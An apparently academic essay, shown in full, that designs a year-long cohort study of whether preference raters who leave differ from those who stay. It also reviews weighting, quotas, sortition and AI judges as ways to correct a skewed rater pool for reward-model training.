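The public datasets cannot settle the question, so somebody would have to collect new data. Following 1,200 new raters on one platform for a year should give a useful answer. The retention rates, hours and costs used to plan such a study are assumptions, so a pilot should test them first.

### Anchor items at entry, each quarter and on leaving

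All 1,200 people rate the same 50 anchor items in their first week, before they get any feedback. Each item is a pair of answers that careful people disagree about, such as the firm and the tactful answer to the tenant. The researchers decide beforehand which answer in each pair is more cautious, and their main measure is how often a rater picks it. They can score other qualities too, but if they tested twenty, one would probably show a statistically significant difference by chance.

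The vendor should offer the anchors as the first paid task after acceptance, because most of the sorting in the back-pain survey happened before the first follow-up. That way, somebody who quits on the third day is still in the data. The vendor should not see the answers, because if it used them to decide who gets work, the researchers would be measuring selection that their own study had caused.

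A few extra items help to separate careless raters from dissenting ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators judge how similar two answers were. It showed some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and included pairs of identical answers. Ten repeats and five identical pairs would be enough here. The researchers should report results with and without the raters who fail these checks, since dropping them might remove a point of view. Each rater should also get the items in a random order, because earlier items affect how people label later ones, as Eckman and colleagues point out.

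Participants then complete a 20-minute questionnaire about their values and circumstances. It should cover factors that might be related to both whether they stay and how they judge, such as experience of online abuse, attitudes to authority, and how long they could manage without this income.

Raters who stay repeat the anchors every quarter. Those who leave get double pay to rate them once more, which shows whether their judgments had changed by the time they left. At the start, the researchers need a private address and consent from everyone, because a vendor that has closed someone's account may not pass on a message. Qureshi and colleagues gave people five weeks to reply and sent up to four weekly reminders, and 59 per cent returned, but raters who were dismissed may be less willing to help.

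Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) show in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* that a dated log of every request and reply can help correct for people who don't answer. They also warn that randomly varying the total number of requests per person is not enough when responses depend on time. The rater study also allows a simpler check, which is to compare the entry ratings of leavers who reply with those of leavers who don't.

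### How many raters the study needs

Suppose that later stayers pick the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time and later leavers 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap *d* at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent ratings, where *p* is the average of the two rates. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.) With *p* at 0.575 and *d* at 0.05, *n* is about 1,560.

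Fifty ratings from one person are not independent, because somebody who likes caution in one comparison tends to like it in the next. If the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is ρ, and each rater supplies *m* of them, the requirement grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With *m* at 50 and ρ at 0.05, it is 3.45.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent ratings per group | Ratings at 50 per rater | Raters per group |
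|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 1,560 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,680 | 33,400 | 668 |

Collecting more ratings from each rater helps only a little. With 200 ratings each, the number of raters needed to detect the 5-point gap falls from 108 to 86, and it can never fall below 78. The correlation, ρ, matters more, and nobody knows its value for real preference raters. In the invented pool, where half the raters choose caution 60 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, ρ is 0.15² / (0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.09. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take 171 raters per group.

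*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows that ignoring variation between annotators can make differences between systems appear statistically significant when they are not. Three annotators scored eight systems on 290 items. The *p*-value for the difference between systems was below 10⁻¹⁶ when the analysis treated the ratings as independent, but 0.76 when it treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for one measure on the DICES data, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items.

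Half of the 1,200 entrants will be offered a bonus to stay, so the basic comparison uses the other 600. If 240 of them remain after a year and 360 leave, the study can reliably detect a gap of about 3 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take nearly 1,400 entrants who are not offered a bonus.

Extra raters cannot make up for a narrow choice of items. If the gap between stayers and leavers varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, using 50 anchors leaves a standard error of 1.4 points in the estimated average gap on contested questions. A bank of 200 anchors, with each rater assigned a fixed set of 50, would halve that error. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that whether extra items or extra raters help more depends on the measure, so the pilot should test the measure that the study will use.

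### Three steps of analysis

The simplest analysis is to wait a year, then compare the first-week ratings of all annotators with those of the annotators who stayed and those who left. *A research note on the potential* (2018) made a similar comparison using the Swiss Household Panel. It compared regression results for everyone in the panel's first wave, in 1999, with results for the people still present in 2014 and for those who had dropped out.

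Suppose 60 per cent of raters left, and at entry those who left had picked the cautious answer 43 per cent of the time and those who stayed 48 per cent. The average at entry was then 45 per cent, and departures raised it by 3 points (0.6 × 5). Practice, new guidelines and strain cannot explain this rise, because all the ratings were made before any of them. But the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed later, or whom the screening had already removed. It also groups people who quit in the second week with those who quit in the eleventh month.

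A survival model makes use of those dates. It estimates the risk that a rater who is still present in month *t* will leave during it:

risk = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*bx* + *cz*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk in that month, *x* is the rater's share of cautious choices at entry, and *z* stands for other recorded traits, such as pay, speed and project. If *b* is zero, caution at entry does not predict leaving. In the invented pool, group A is 30 points more cautious than group B and leaves at a third of group B's rate, so each extra 10 points of caution lowers the monthly risk by about 31 per cent. The model can include people who joined on different dates or have not left when the study ends.

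The analysts should fit the model separately for people who quit, people the vendor removed and people whose project closed. If cautious raters stay longer only because the vendor removes fewer of them, the vendor can change its screening, but that would not help if bold raters quit of their own accord. In both cases *b* shows only an association, since entry taste may stand in for something the questionnaire missed.

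The survival model has two other weaknesses. With fifty anchors and ρ at 0.05, about 28 per cent of the variation in raters' taste scores is chance, which makes the link between taste and leaving look weaker than it is. The model also uses only first-week scores, so if a rater became bolder in month five and left in month six because of it, the model would not capture the connection.

A joint model deals with both problems by fitting the ratings and the departures together:

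log-odds of a cautious choice = item + taste,

log of the risk of leaving = month + *k* × taste.

Taste is now an unobserved quantity that can change over time, and the model estimates it from all of a person's ratings. *k* measures how strongly current taste affects leaving, but nobody sees the current taste of people who have just left, except those who answer the exit request.

*Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) explains how a sample of new people can supply part of the information lost when participants leave. In the simplest case, everyone answers a yes-or-no question in a first round, and some leave before the second. Two possible answers in each round, with staying or leaving, make eight combinations, each with an unknown probability. Data from the original participants and from a new sample in the second round give seven equations, so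 the eighth has to come from an assumption. The usual assumption is that the two answers affect leaving separately and not in combination.

The researchers tested the method on 500 simulated datasets in which leaving depended partly on the unseen second answer. A model that assumed leaving depended only on recorded data estimated a baseline rate of 63 per cent when the true rate was 57 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true rate. The joint model's estimates of that rate were correct on average. However, the simulated data met the joint model's assumption, and data from real raters might not. If switching from cautious to bold made raters especially likely to leave, the model would not fully correct for it.

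### Fresh samples of new raters

Survey organisations call such newcomers a refreshment sample. The Understanding America Study, an internet panel whose members answer surveys once or twice a month, loses 7 to 8 per cent of its members a year and often recruits new ones several times a year. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) found that one of the panel's refreshment samples contained more people who were depressed and fewer with a college degree than the group that had stayed. The paper calls such differences inconclusive, but says they suggest that analysing only those who stayed may mislead.

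The rater study would recruit 200 new people after three months and 200 more after nine, and ask them to rate the same anchors. A vendor that hires continuously could do this easily. As Deng and colleagues note about household surveys with staggered cohorts, each new cohort's first interview serves as a fresh sample for the older ones. This works only if the vendor still recruits from the same sources. If a technology company has just laid off thousands of people, the newcomers may differ from last year's entrants for reasons unrelated to retention.

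The cohorts start at months 0, 3 and 9 so that the gaps between them are uneven, one quarter and then two. Okubo proves that a panel refreshed at equal intervals of more than one round cannot show whether the effect of experience speeds up or levels off. With these uneven gaps, researchers can find out if they also follow the new cohorts and can assume that selection works the same way in all of them.

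When raters both leave and change, a fresh sample can only narrow the average effect of experience on the stayers to a range. Okubo calculates that this range is 0.7 standard deviations wide at 80 per cent retention, for an outcome that follows a bell curve. By the same formula, it is about 1.9 standard deviations wide at 40 per cent retention, or 25 points on the anchors. Following the original cohort for more rounds does not narrow the range unless the researchers assume something about how selection in one round relates to selection in the next. The entry ratings help only if stayers would have kept their initial lead in caution without the experience.

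### Bonuses assigned at random

The study therefore also needs to keep some people who would otherwise have left. At entry, it promises a random half of the 1,200 raters a day's pay for every quarter they remain, whatever they choose and however much they work. Ritchey and colleagues kept more people in their experiment by doubling the pay, but they didn't know how the additional people who stayed differed from the rest.

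Random assignment makes the two halves alike at the start, apart from chance. Suppose that after a year 40 per cent of the ordinary group remain and pick the cautious answer 52 per cent of the time, while 60 per cent of the bonus group remain and pick it 48 per cent of the time. Among every 100 people in the bonus group, about 40 would have stayed anyway and 20 stayed for the money. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the shares who stay without and with the bonus, and *y*₀ and *y*₁ are their rates of cautious choices, the rate for those 20 people is

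(*r*₁*y*₁ − *r*₀*y*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀) = (28.8 − 20.8) / 20 = 40 per cent.

The annotators who stayed only because of the bonus are 12 points less cautious than those who would have stayed without it. Nobody can tell which individuals needed the bonus, but the calculation gives their average judgment after a year of work, which the ordinary group's records can't contain.

The calculation assumes that the bonus doesn't drive anyone away or change how anyone rates. Raters who worry less about money might, for example, feel freer to mark an answer down. The researchers can look for this by comparing how much raters in each half have changed since entry, but a difference could also come from the extra people the bonus kept.

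Precision is a bigger problem. The 12-point gap comes from multiplying a 4-point difference between the halves by three, which also triples the error. With 1,200 entrants, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points between the people kept by the bonus and those who would have stayed anyway.

Survey researchers have used randomly assigned payments to find differences that weighting misses. Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, analysed a Swiss election survey that offered randomly chosen people an incentive. The incentive brought in people with more nationalist opinions than those who would have answered anyway, and weighting by recorded traits did not account for the difference. Bailey (2024), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, recommends this kind of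 random variation when the decision to respond depends on the answer a person would give.

The annotators a bonus retains may still be a poor guide to those who leave anyway. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown that could be checked against official records for the whole population. Higher payments raised participation, but the people they brought in were even less like the non-participants than those who took part for lower payments. Reminders shifted the mix of participants in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that some non-participants had seen the invitation and thought the payment too low, while others had never seen it.

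Raters probably leave for similarly mixed reasons. A bonus may keep someone who finds the pay too low, but not someone who falls ill or whose project closes. The exit follow-up might reach some of these other leavers. If they judge differently from the people kept by the bonus, the 40 per cent in the example should not be applied to all leavers.

### From the labels to the reward model

A shift in the labels matters only if it carries over into a reward model trained on them. Fifty anchors are too few to train one, so in the first week each of the 600 entrants without a bonus also labels 67 comparisons from a bank of 8,000, which gives each comparison labels from five entrants. If 40 per cent of entrants stay, about 7,400 comparisons will have a label from at least one stayer. After a year the stayers label those 7,400 again, each taking comparisons they have not seen before.

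The researchers build three training sets over these same items, with one label per comparison:

- a first-week label from any entrant, chosen at random;
- a first-week label from someone who later stayed;
- a label from a stayer after a year.

Researchers could train one reward model on all entrants' first-week labels and another on the first-week labels of only those who later stayed. Any systematic difference between the two models would come from who stayed. If a third model, trained on the stayers' labels from a year later, differed systematically from the second, that would mean the stayers' judgments had changed.

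Reward models also differ by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 models per task and size on the same data, changing only the random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models' accuracy on familiar data varied by about a point or less, but when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and found that the score gap between preferred and rejected answers had an average variance of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for this test, and chance variation may be largest on the prompts where taste matters most.

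The study should train ten models on each set, using the same ten seeds and the same starting model. It also has to account for chance in which raters are in the pool, which varying the seeds does not capture. To do this, the researchers can draw 240 entrants at random, treat them as the stayers, and train the models again. If they repeat this for 19 random groups, and the real stayers' models differ from the full pool's by more than any random group's models do, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty.

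The test prompts should be contested and absent from the training data. They should include new wordings of familiar questions as well as new subjects, because a test on new subjects alone could miss most of a skew. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on survey answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying the mix in steps of 10 per cent. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. On other questions they leaned the same way, but less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the answers.

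Liu and colleagues also found that the training method affected the size of the lean more than the choice of model did. A developer who finds a difference between the reward models should therefore use its usual method to tune a chat model on each before deciding how much the difference matters.

### Results that would settle the matter

The researchers should publish their thresholds before they see any results. Two percentage points is a reasonable limit for the shift in the pool's average, because tuning can amplify even a shift that small. If raters choose the cautious answer 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, the tuning formula with β at 0.1 raises the model's rate of giving that answer from 50 to 69 per cent.

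| Verdict | Shift in entry ratings caused by departures | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The whole 95% interval lies beyond 2 points in one direction | The real stayers' models differ by more than all 19 random draws, in the same direction |
| Bounded | The interval crosses the 2-point limit | Any result; report the largest shift that the data allow |
| Refuted for this pool | The whole interval lies within 2 points of zero | The difference is within the range of the random draws |

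If the labels shift clearly but the reward models don't, selection is real, but this kind of training doesn't pass a detectable amount of its effect on to the models. If the labels don't shift but the models differ, the first possibility to check is a shift on a group of items that the anchors don't cover.

The interval for the shift would extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate. If departures had no effect, the whole interval would have about a 74 per cent chance of falling within the limit. The study would almost certainly detect a 5-point shift. If the true shift were 3 points, though, it would confirm the worry only about one time in three and would nearly always report a bound otherwise.

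### Who could run it, and the cost

The anchors and their checks take just over an hour and a half at 90 seconds per comparison, and the questionnaire brings the entry session to two hours. The table uses pay rates of 15 dollars an hour, the median in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, and 50 dollars an hour, the rate Al Bayan gives for general tasks. It assumes 60 per cent of leavers reply and excludes platform fees, salaries and computing.

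| Part | Hours of pay | At $15 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry session for 1,200 people | 2,400 | $36,000 | $120,000 |
| Quarterly repeats | 4,740 | $71,000 | $237,000 |
| Exit ratings at double pay | 1,080 | $16,000 | $54,000 |
| Two fresh samples, with repeats | 1,620 | $24,000 | $81,000 |
| Labels for the reward models | 1,200 | $18,000 | $60,000 |
| Retention bonuses | 14,100 | $212,000 | $705,000 |
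| Total | 25,140 | $377,000 | $1,257,000 |

At the lower rate, the study would cost less than the half-million-dollar contract that Lambert calls fairly small. Bonuses make up more than half the cost, and a day's pay each quarter might not be enough to raise retention from 40 to 60 per cent, so the pilot should try several amounts. The cheapest useful version would give 600 entrants the two-hour session and then only record who leaves, when and why. It would cost 18,000 dollars at the lower rate and 60,000 at the higher one, and would support both the comparison of entry ratings and the survival model.

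Platforms are best placed to run the cohort study, because they control the first task, know why accounts close and can pay bonuses. They also have a reason to avoid an embarrassing result, so an outside group should hold the anchor answers and publish the analysis plan. A developer could require the entry session in its contract with a vendor and train the reward models on its own comparisons, which outsiders can't see.

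Outside researchers could run the whole study on a smaller scale by hiring raters through Prolific for a year of part-time work and training open reward models on their choices. They would have full records and could publish them in summary. But they would be measuring who stays in a job they had designed, with their own pay, deadlines and removal rules. A commercial project that sets tight time limits and closes without notice might keep quite different people.

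## Whom should the raters represent, and can a skewed pool be corrected?

Suppose a study like this found that a pool had become several points more cautious because bolder raters had left. Whether the developer should undo the change depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne describes three possible roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority over the model's behaviour because they represent the people it affects.

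### One pool, three verdicts

In the invented pool with two kinds of rater, the cautious group stays longer, which raises the average from 45 per cent among entrants to 52.5. If the raters' job is to extend the judgment of designers who favour caution, this is a success, because the pool now imitates them more closely. If the raters are meant to show what users want, and users divide evenly between the two tastes, the new figure is wrong. If the raters have authority as representatives, the bold group has lost some of its influence, which is unjust even if caution is wise.

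OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, so it made sense for them to screen applicants for agreement. On this account, a company can overrule any rater it thinks is wrong, and it remains fully responsible for what the model says. Coyne adds that a company has a fair claim to decide how its own product sounds. But a handful of employees then decide for everyone who uses the model, which Coyne thinks risks elitism and paternalism.

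Anthropic let the raters of its early assistant interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as a search for evidence. A crowd of raters can know more than its employer. If five people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 such people is right about 98 per cent of the time. Losing raters weakens the evidence if those who stay share a blind spot or if those who leave could recognise a harm that others miss, but losing careless raters improves it. But some questions, such as whether to be firm or tactful with the tenant, may have no right answer. On those questions, raters' answers can only be evidence of what some community prefers, and the simplest way to get that evidence is to make the pool resemble the community.

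The case for giving raters authority is strongest on questions where reasonable people keep disagreeing and the answer affects all of them. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. To the objection that the company writes their instructions and can dismiss them, he replies that governments set up independent agencies and keep their distance, and that a company could do the same. But he thinks raters acquire authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to it. An ordinary vendor's pool meets neither condition, so its raters have little authority to lose. The charge of injustice applies mainly to a company that claims to let the public decide while keeping only the raters who agree with it. Coyne warns that such a company appears to share responsibility for the model without giving up control.

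He recommends collecting data separately for different kinds of questions. Designers can choose between an excited and a neutral tone, knowledgeable raters can check a medication dose, and a sample of the community can judge whether song lyrics are offensive. Representatives with authority should decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. A developer who follows this advice would not correct a whole dataset with one set of weights, because weighting the dosage labels to match the public's opinions could make those labels less accurate.

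### Weighting a pool to match a population

Where the raters ought to resemble a population, the standard correction is post-stratification. The analyst sorts raters into groups and gives every member of a group the weight

*w* = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool.

In the invented example, the mature pool is 75 per cent group A and 25 per cent group B, while the population is split evenly. Each member of A therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and each member of B gets 0.5/0.25, or 2. The weighted average is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30, which restores the 45 per cent. If the developer also applies these weights to each rater's choices when training the reward model, the tuned model in the earlier example with β at 0.1 gives cautious answers 12 per cent of the time again, down from 73.

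*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) expresses a pool's preference as the sum of each group's preference multiplied by that group's share of the feedback. Post-stratification changes only the shares. Unlike the weighting in the back-pain survey, it needs no records of the people who left, and it can also correct for skewed recruiting or screening. But it requires figures for the reference population. A census describes all adults, so a developer whose reference population is its own users would have to survey them.

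Six age bands, two sexes, five regions and four levels of education make 240 combinations, more than a pool of 200 raters could fill. In their course on survey methods, Eckman and colleagues list two ways to handle this. Raking adjusts the weights until the pool matches the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until it matches on all of them at once. Multilevel regression with post-stratification uses a model to estimate the opinion of every small group, then averages the estimates by population share. For a group with few raters, the model also uses data from similar groups.

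### The PAIR experiment

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-stratification improves a trained model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the labels of under-represented raters. They started with 3,000 English tweets, each judged by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech. They drew 12 judgments per tweet and used the share of people who said yes, *p*, as a baseline.

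They then simulated a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict raters. A lenient rater calls a tweet offensive with probability *p* − *d* and a strict one with probability *p* + *d*, with both kept between 0 and 1. They varied *d* from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training sets.

| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
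| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

The corrected set starts from the pool of six lenient and three strict raters. Lenient raters make up two-thirds of that pool but half the population, so their weight is 0.75, and the strict raters' weight is 1.5. Copying labels requires whole numbers, so the researchers multiplied both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, which means adding one copy of every strict label.

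They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the tweets, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured calibration error and F1. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability the classifier gives and the share of people who said yes. F1 combines the share of offensive tweets that the classifier detects with the share of its "offensive" labels that are correct, and depends only on its yes-or-no labels.

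The correction worked for offensive language. The skewed pools produced worse calibration, increasingly so as *d* grew, while the corrected set did about as well as the representative one throughout. F1 hardly differed between the four sets, because a skew can shift the percentages without changing the majority verdict. If 70 per cent of people find a tweet offensive and *d* is 0.2, for example, the representative pool gives 70 per cent, the pool of six and three gives 63 and the pool of nine and three gives 60. Preference training is more exposed to this error than a yes-or-no classifier, because a reward model would turn 70 and 60 per cent into reward gaps of 0.85 and 0.41. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the right answer could miss the skew.

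The results for hate speech were less clear. Only about 17 per cent of the labels were positive, and copying the strict labels improved neither measure. With *d* between 0.10 and 0.20, the classifier trained on representative data had the worst calibration of the four. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation. It also seems to matter a good deal that the simulated rates can't fall below zero. If nobody in the original data called a tweet hateful and *d* is 0.2, lenient raters stay at zero and strict ones rise to 20 per cent. The representative pool then averages 10 per cent and the pool of nine lenient and three strict raters only 5, so the more skewed pool is closer to the baseline of zero that the researchers used to score the classifier. On tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of the original raters had flagged, where this can't happen, the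 correction seemed to help with hate speech too.

### Where weights fail

The simulation was a favourable test because the two types of rater accounted for every systematic difference in the labels, and the researchers knew each rater's type. A vendor knows a rater's age and country, but even these may be wrong because some annotators misreport them. Restoring a pool's demographics may narrow a gap in its answers without closing it, as in the back-pain study, and weights can't recover unrecorded views or a group that has left entirely.

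Copies add no new opinions either. The corrected set has 12 labels per tweet, but the formula for the effective number of raters gives 8. Large weights reduce the effective number much more. If a group makes up half the population but only 4 of a pool's 200 raters, each of the four gets a weight of 25, and the effective number of raters falls to about 16. Limiting the weights to 5 would raise it to about 95, but the group would then have only 17 per cent of the influence instead of half.

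### A trial on real preference data

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried both weights and quotas on PRISM, with US adults as the target population. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that picks members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters. The panel roughly matched the target on seven traits, including religion, education and age. They trained one model on only the panel's 5,737 comparisons. They trained another on all 57,750, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. For both models, they divided the weight of each comparison by the number its rater had supplied, so prolific raters had no extra influence.

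The researchers judged the results against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the clauses and ranked the models' answers. The weighted model beat the one trained on the full, unweighted pool 52.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4), and the panel's model beat it 61.8 per cent of the time.

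Better representation is unlikely to explain the panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same training objective when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, yet the panel's model did far better. They tested only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the weighted model went through the full pool's data twice. A third model, trained on 9,541 comparisons from a US sample that PRISM's creators had marked as representative, came between the two, so the models trained on less data did better. The order held when the researchers shortened the training on the two small datasets, but the panel's model still made about 12 passes through its data. A fair test would add a model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas.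 The panel's own representativeness is also limited, since only 56 of its members took part from the United States.

The 52.0 per cent is the more trustworthy figure for weighting. The gain is small and combines the effects of the demographic weights and of giving each rater equal influence.

### Changing who rates

Other remedies act earlier, before the labels reach the analyst, or treat raters as individuals.

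| Remedy | Point of selection it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on labels per rater | Doing many tasks or few | Discarded labels, or less work for keen raters |
| Quotas | Applying and passing the screening | Slower hiring and more personal data |
| Planned replacement | Staying or leaving | Training newcomers and losing experience |
| A model with a term for each rater | None, since it adjusts afterwards | Lasting identifiers and many labels from each person |
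| Better pay and conditions | Applying, and staying or leaving | A larger wage bill |
| Random sampling | Hearing of the work | Expensive recruiting, with many refusals |

The simplest correction is a cap on labels per rater. In the earlier pool of 200 raters, 20 did 80 per cent of the work. If that pool produced 10,000 labels, a limit of 100 each would discard 6,000 but raise the effective number of raters from 31 to 72. Giving each rater equal influence, as Sana and colleagues did, is a gentler version that discards nothing, and their 52.0 per cent is the nearest evidence on how much it helps. However, PRISM was a one-off study, and its workloads were probably far more equal than those in Anthropic's early pool. A cap also limits what people can earn, so it might drive out the raters who depend on the work.

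Choosing quotas requires evidence about which traits affect preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. This makes it more worrying that nobody in Anthropic's survey of its select workers was 55 or older. But many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move one several places. The researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to balanced samples.

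At £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per comparison, the roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost £54,000 before fees, so quotas are affordable for an evaluation. Quotas can balance the raters across a dataset, but not the raters of each item. If three people label an item, there is a 73 per cent chance that none comes from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool.

Raters in a balanced pool also need suitable answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 21 models' answers in English matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", which takes almost no extra effort, raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent.

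Replacing raters on a schedule gives a difference in retention less time to skew the pool. If the vendor in the invented example hires equally from both groups but ends every contract after six months, the pool's average settles at 46.6 per cent instead of 52.5. Hiring three members of B for every member of A would remove the skew completely, because members of A stay three times as long, but the vendor would need to be able to tell the groups apart. Fixed terms don't require that. However, they dismiss people who want to stay, and the returning workers in the COVID-19 study were generally at least as accurate as new ones.

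A model with a term for each rater preserves their disagreements until the developer decides how to combine them. Coyne describes "jury learning", in which a model learns to predict each annotator's labels and the developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. Someone who left after 200 comparisons could still be on the jury, but the model would have to predict their views on issues they had never judged, and this approach assumes that their taste has not changed. PluriHarms gives the approach some support, since safety models predicted its ratings better when the researchers fitted them to individuals. Petrova and colleagues use a simpler version that adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics, and then weight the results to the census.

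In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs no group labels, because it infers which mixes of opinion could have produced the comparisons. Suppose, for example, that raters prefer the cautious answer to the balanced one 60 per cent of the time and never prefer the bold answer to the balanced one. Then nobody can favour the bold answer most, at most 60 per cent can favour the cautious one, and at most 40 per cent the balanced one. The shares add up to 100, so they must be exactly 60 and 40. With more varied choices, the data would narrow the range of possible shares but not settle them. The method describes only the people who rated, so it can't recover the opinions of those who had already left.

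Better pay and conditions address the reasons people leave. Doubling the pay cut dropout in Ritchey and colleagues' experiment, but nobody knows whether it kept raters with a broader mix of tastes. Some improvements would be fairly cheap. If a data worker has 29 paid hours a week and spends another three waiting for tasks, paying for the waiting adds about 10 per cent to the wage bill, and it could keep people who cannot afford unpaid hours. Eckman and colleagues' course treats high turnover as a sign that harmful material takes a toll on workers, so limiting exposure might help too. Unlike weighting, these measures are worth having even if they don't change the average judgment.

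Random sampling would reach people who never see a vendor's advert, but it doesn't control who accepts. If 6 per cent of the people invited from group A agree to rate and 3 per cent of those from group B do, inviting equal numbers from each group produces a pool that is two-thirds A. In a comparison that Pew published in 2016, its own randomly recruited panel was off by an average of 7.8 percentage points across 20 benchmarks. Six opt-in samples were off by 5.8 to 8.1 points, so the best of them was more accurate than the random sample. Sampling methods have changed since then, but a developer shouldn't assume that more expensive recruiting will give a more representative pool.

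### Replacing the raters with AI

The same version of an AI judge can label every batch, which removes drift due to retention and may improve the labels on some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI models and crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. Agreement with the coders averaged 0.33 for the AI models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. This closer agreement is a good reason to use AI models if the aim is to extend the judgment of whoever wrote the instructions. It is weaker evidence that the models represent the public, because crowdworkers can disagree with coders out of carelessness or because they see the text differently.

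AI judges match people less reliably on preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that AI judges' preferences among long answers differ substantially from people's, and that the differences vary with the dataset. The judges sometimes responded to superficial features such as an answer's length or a citation's year. Part of the difference may be easy to fix by giving judges web access, so that they can look up cited sources as people can. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares the qualities that AI models associate with engaging answers against real users' engagement with answers online. The models' preferences were consistent but did not necessarily match the users' behaviour, and may have given too much weight to explicit logical structure. Consistency is therefore a poor test of a judge, although engagement is also an imperfect measure of what people value.

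The judge may also preserve the preferences of an earlier pool. The model that wrote the critiques in *Constitutional AI* had learned from raters what was helpful, and raters who had left before then had no further influence on it. If a developer trains a judge on the mature invented pool and then stops using raters, the 7.5-point skew remains in every later batch. The skew could even grow. If the tuned model from the earlier example, which gives the cautious answer 73 per cent of the time, became the judge and preferred that answer just as often, the same formula implies that the next model would give it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This is an extreme case, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one, and developers give judges written principles that can override inherited preferences. A researcher would need a real judge's training records to find out how much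 of an old pool's preferences it retains, and companies keep those records private.

Written principles can come from the public instead of the company. The constitution that Sana and colleagues used was based on 1,127 proposed statements and 38,252 votes. Coyne thinks that an AI judge applying such a document extends the judgment of the people who wrote it, so the authority account can apply even to a system with no raters. Rater retention doesn't matter in such a system, but the judge still has to interpret every clause, and the people who help draft the document are partly self-selected.

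Developers can check an AI judge's interpretations only against people. Eckman and colleagues warn in their course that evaluation without humans becomes circular, because AI labels cannot validate themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers a way to make the comparison by treating reward models and language models as annotators and recording which answer each prefers alongside the human choices. The human sample can be much smaller than a training set. If 400 randomly chosen users each compare the same two answers, the share who prefer the cautious one has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.
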